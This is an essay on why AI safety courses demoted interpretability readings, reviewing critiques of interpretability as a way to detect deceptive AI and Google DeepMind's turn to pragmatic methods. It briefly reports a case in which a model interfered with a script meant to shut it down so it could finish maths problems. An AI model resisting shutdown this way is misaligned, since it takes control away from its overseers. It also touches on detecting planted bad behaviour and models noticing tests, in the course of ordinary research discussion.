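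The interpretability session had both the highest-rated readings of the June round and the most complaints. One possible reason is that people who gave up on an article didn't rate it, so a high rating could hide a problem for a large minority. In an invented example, 60 of 100 participants have a technical background and rate an article 4.7 out of 5. The other 40 would rate it 3.5, but only ten of them finish it. The average of the 70 ratings is about 4.5, but it would have been 4.2 if everyone had finished.

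Some participants wanted difficult material. In the March 2024 survey, 6 per cent of responses asked for more technical content, while 3 per cent complained about the course's intensity or inaccurate reading times. Some interviewees in the June round suggested cutting theory in favour of empirical work such as mechanistic interpretability. Attendance in the March round held up fairly well, with three-quarters of participants still coming to the session after interpretability.

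Difficulty is still the best explanation for why *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* were demoted, because it fits both the complaints and the timing. It doesn't explain why *Feature Visualization* was dropped, since BlueDot had recommended it to less technical readers as an easier starting point.

### Replacement by explainers

BlueDot's explainer at first appeared alongside the research articles, so the team does not seem to have written it to replace them.

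Explainers don't seem to be the reason the original articles were dropped. BlueDot Impact devotes much of its explainer to *Zoom In*'s account of features, circuits and universality, and warns that researchers have no agreed definition of a feature or a circuit and don't all accept the article's claims. Yet BlueDot kept *Zoom In* as a core reading alongside the explainer and made *Toy Models* optional, although the explainer covers superposition in much less depth than it covers the ideas in *Zoom In*.

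Scott Alexander's essay is a better case, since it replaced the article it explains. But Alexander wrote it when *Towards Monosemanticity* was "recently out", so it was probably available before BlueDot assigned the original in March 2024. Having an easier text available was not enough to make the team switch, but the complaints about difficulty may have given them a reason to.

People who write explainers may not fully understand the research. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander warns that he might "just barely, sort of understand this" after talking to people who know more. But participants like accessible formats. In March 2024 they gave BlueDot's core videos an average rating of 4.5, compared with 4.3 for core resources in general. An organiser who used BlueDot's readings writes in *I made an AI safety fellowship* that some students got the most out of a session with a video on building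 a GPT model from scratch. Explainers probably made it easier for organisers to drop articles they already had a reason to drop.

### Courses began to ask whether interpretability helps

Another possibility is that organisers needed the time to cover whether interpretability makes AI safer. BlueDot's later alignment list supports this, since two core posts on that question replaced research articles.

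The adapted early list of 2021 already had a core reading on this question. The main change is that courses now also assign sceptical answers to it. Better discussions don't seem to have been BlueDot's reason for the change, since Jones found after the March 2024 round that asking participants whether a proposal would be useful was generally less productive than asking how they could improve it.

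Charbel-Raphaël, whose post became a core reading, teaches interpretability for a different reason. He thinks its best use may be outreach, because even unpolished introductions to it engaged his students more than carefully prepared sessions on risks and solutions. He therefore schedules it early in his seminar to catch their attention. A lecturer who shares most of his doubts about the research could still teach it prominently.

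#### The case against relying on interpretability

In his post, Charbel-Raphaël responds to Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. He argues that other methods probably work better for almost every purpose on the list.

One of Charbel-Raphaël's examples comes from the Thread. Nanda had suggested that induction heads could help researchers predict sudden gains in ability during training. He replies that researchers could already see the gain by regularly testing whether a model could copy random sequences. The heads helped explain the gain only after these tests had revealed it.

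He is also sceptical about detecting deception. Finding the part of a network that represents lying would not show whether the model lies, since the model would also need that part to process a novel in which characters lie. A model might also have no plan to deceive anyone until an opportunity arises. He quotes a comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which needn't have any plan for what it would do in a jungle, so there may be no such plan to find by inspecting it in the factory.

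Richard Ngo, who had designed the original course, strongly disagreed in a comment. He thought big breakthroughs led to uses nobody could have foreseen, and gave the example of trying to list the applications of electricity before anyone knew how it worked. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

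Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought mechanistic interpretability would have to succeed "very ambitiously" to be useful, and that it was far from doing so. He wanted explanations good enough to build a model that performs as well as the original would have after 90 per cent of its training. Distill's work on curve detectors, one of the field's most thorough explanations, accounted for about half of the loss, by his estimate. He thought this was probably equivalent to well under 10 per cent of the training.

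The two figures differ so much because early progress in training takes little computing power. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same improvement, and a model has had six such increases. A model with half the improvement has had only three, so it has used a thousandth of the computing power. An explanation can therefore seem half complete and still miss what the model learned from nearly all of its computing power.

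Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended the research as a way to create new tools for other safety methods. For example, if two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge, each might be able to point to what the other was "thinking about". He added that several of the objections would apply equally to any attempt to build aligned models. Abram Demski replied that unimpressive results so far were a reason to do better research, but he still wished the post were required reading for anyone considering a career in interpretability. BlueDot required all its participants to read the post.

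In a later review of his own claims, Charbel-Raphaël said he had been too confident that sparse autoencoders would not work, and that calling auditing for deception "out of reach" was now slightly too strong. He was surprised that simple probes could detect deliberately planted bad behaviour, and he no longer thought the research was too dangerous to publish. But he still believed that too many newcomers worked on interpretability, and was pleased that ARENA and ML4Good had broadened their curricula. The review is in the comments below the original post, where participants could easily miss it.

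#### Can anyone summarise a large model?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the project can succeed even in principle. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could fully explain its behaviour, a much smaller model could do the same job. A summary also has to leave out rare cases, which may be the most dangerous ones.

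They also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be responsible, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The essay, published by AI Frontiers, recommends looking for patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual circuits. Hendrycks has worked on this alternative, so he may not be a neutral judge of it.

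The argument about length is weaker against an explanation that isn't meant to be short. Greenblatt estimated that a full account of a trillion-parameter model might run to 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. No person could read it all, but a researcher could search it for the answer to one question. The poor record is the more serious objection, because such an account only helps if somebody can produce it.

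*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* considers the milder position that researchers should improve models first and look for deeper theories later. It argues that people who hold this view should still want someone else to attempt the analysis.

#### One safeguard among several

More recently, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda gives up his earlier view that studying a model's internals is the realistic way to make very reliable safeguards. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI can easily fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda accepts that tests of behaviour are unreliable, but thinks interpretability has equally serious problems. Superposition and imperfect tools leave part of every model unexplained, and researchers can't show that deception is absent from that part.

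Nanda recommends combining methods. Researchers could read a model's chain of thought, ask many copies of it the same question and compare the answers, or test it in situations designed to tempt it to misbehave. Interpretability would add further evidence, and it doesn't fail in the same way as these methods. Nanda admits he isn't very confident about what future research might achieve, especially once AI systems do much of it.

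One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that portion and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that explanations so far covered about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they addressed. A third thought a model's internals might be more trustworthy than its answers in real products, because companies work so hard to make the answers sound friendly.

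Some critics argue more generally that a network could in theory hide deception as securely as encryption hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that training finds only algorithms that can be learned, and these are unlikely to be hidden that securely.

Most of this debate requires little knowledge of superposition or attention heads, so the critiques are practical for groups with mixed backgrounds. That may have been another reason to assign them. The exception is Greenblatt's argument, which is easier to judge after seeing how detailed Distill's work on curve detectors is.

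### What researchers now believe

Some of the researchers behind these articles have changed their minds about what interpretability can achieve, but that probably isn't why BlueDot demoted the articles, because most of the change seems to have come later. BlueDot seems to have settled its later alignment list in late 2024 or early 2025, whereas the clearest reversals date from March 2025 onwards. Those reversals could have influenced Technical AI Safety, but BlueDot's stated reasons for the redesign don't mention them.

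#### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In his July 2024 talk *Mechanistic Interpretability: A Whirlwind Tour*, Nanda said the field's core hypothesis was that models learn algorithms humans can understand. Researchers had to reverse-engineer these algorithms without fooling themselves.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. That July, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda described the most ambitious vision for interpretability as "probably dead". He had once thought the field had a small chance of enormous success, but now thought it had a high chance of moderate success.

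Late in 2025, Nanda's team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommended that researchers choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, find a task that measures their progress toward it, and try simple methods, such as prompting and probes, before inventing complicated ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model notices that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

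Nanda gave Wiblin an example from his own team, in which a model interfered with a script that would have shut it down. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers only needed to read the model's chain of thought, not examine its neurons, to find that it believed it had to finish a set of maths problems first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important, it stopped resisting.

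These results are a reason to spend less time on sparse autoencoders, but they don't show that the superposition hypothesis is false. A model may well store more features than it has dimensions even if the best-known tool for separating them is disappointing. A course could therefore keep *Toy Models* and present *Towards Monosemanticity* as one attempt at a solution, with DeepMind's results alongside it.

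The pragmatic approach is a stronger reason to make *Toy Models* optional, since newcomers don't need the article to train a probe or read a chain of thought. But it would still help them interpret a probe's mistakes, because a probe for one feature can respond to another if the two overlap.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) criticizes the new direction, warning that researchers who have to beat simple methods on a measurable task will keep whatever scores well, even if it teaches them nothing about how the model works. The reading group at UC Berkeley assigned both the DeepMind team's essay and *Towards Monosemanticity* so participants could compare the pragmatic and ambitious approaches to interpretability.

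#### How many neurons have a clear meaning?

*Toy Models* offers an explanation for neurons with several unrelated meanings, but it doesn't settle how common they are in language models.

How easily people can interpret neurons depends partly on a model's design. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of a 2022 article from the Thread, people could quickly find a clear explanation for only 35 per cent of the neurons in an ordinary model. Changing the design raised this to 60 per cent, though it may have made some other features even harder to interpret.

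The answer also depends on how researchers count, as the example of three features in two neurons shows. If the first feature's arrow points along the first neuron, the activations are:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Both neurons respond to more than one feature, but if we count positive and negative activations separately, three of the four cases each correspond to a single feature. Neuron 1 is positive only for A, and neuron 2 is positive only for B and negative only for C. A negative activation of neuron 1 could mean B or C. The three features still share two dimensions.

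Turning all three arrows by 15 degrees leaves only two clear cases, but it doesn't change the features the network reconstructs. In the formula from *Toy Models*, a rotation R replaces W with RW, and

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

because a rotation followed by its reverse has no effect. The basic toy model therefore doesn't predict whether individual neurons will be easy to understand. Most neurons in a real language model also apply a nonlinear step to their own activation, which can give training a reason to line features up with them.

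A course can use *Toy Models* to teach how features share dimensions, but not to show how many neurons in a language model have several unrelated meanings, because the article studies only small networks and artificial data.

#### Tools that describe a model's activity in words

Natural language autoencoders, which MIT's student group added to its curriculum in summer 2026, give organisers another reason to leave out *Toy Models*. These tools describe a model's activity in plain English, so a newcomer can start using them without learning how features overlap. Checking the descriptions is harder, and *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that the part of the tool that writes the text can make things up, and that users can't trace which part of the activity led to a particular statement. Participants who have worked through a small network by hand would at least know what a better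 explanation could look like.
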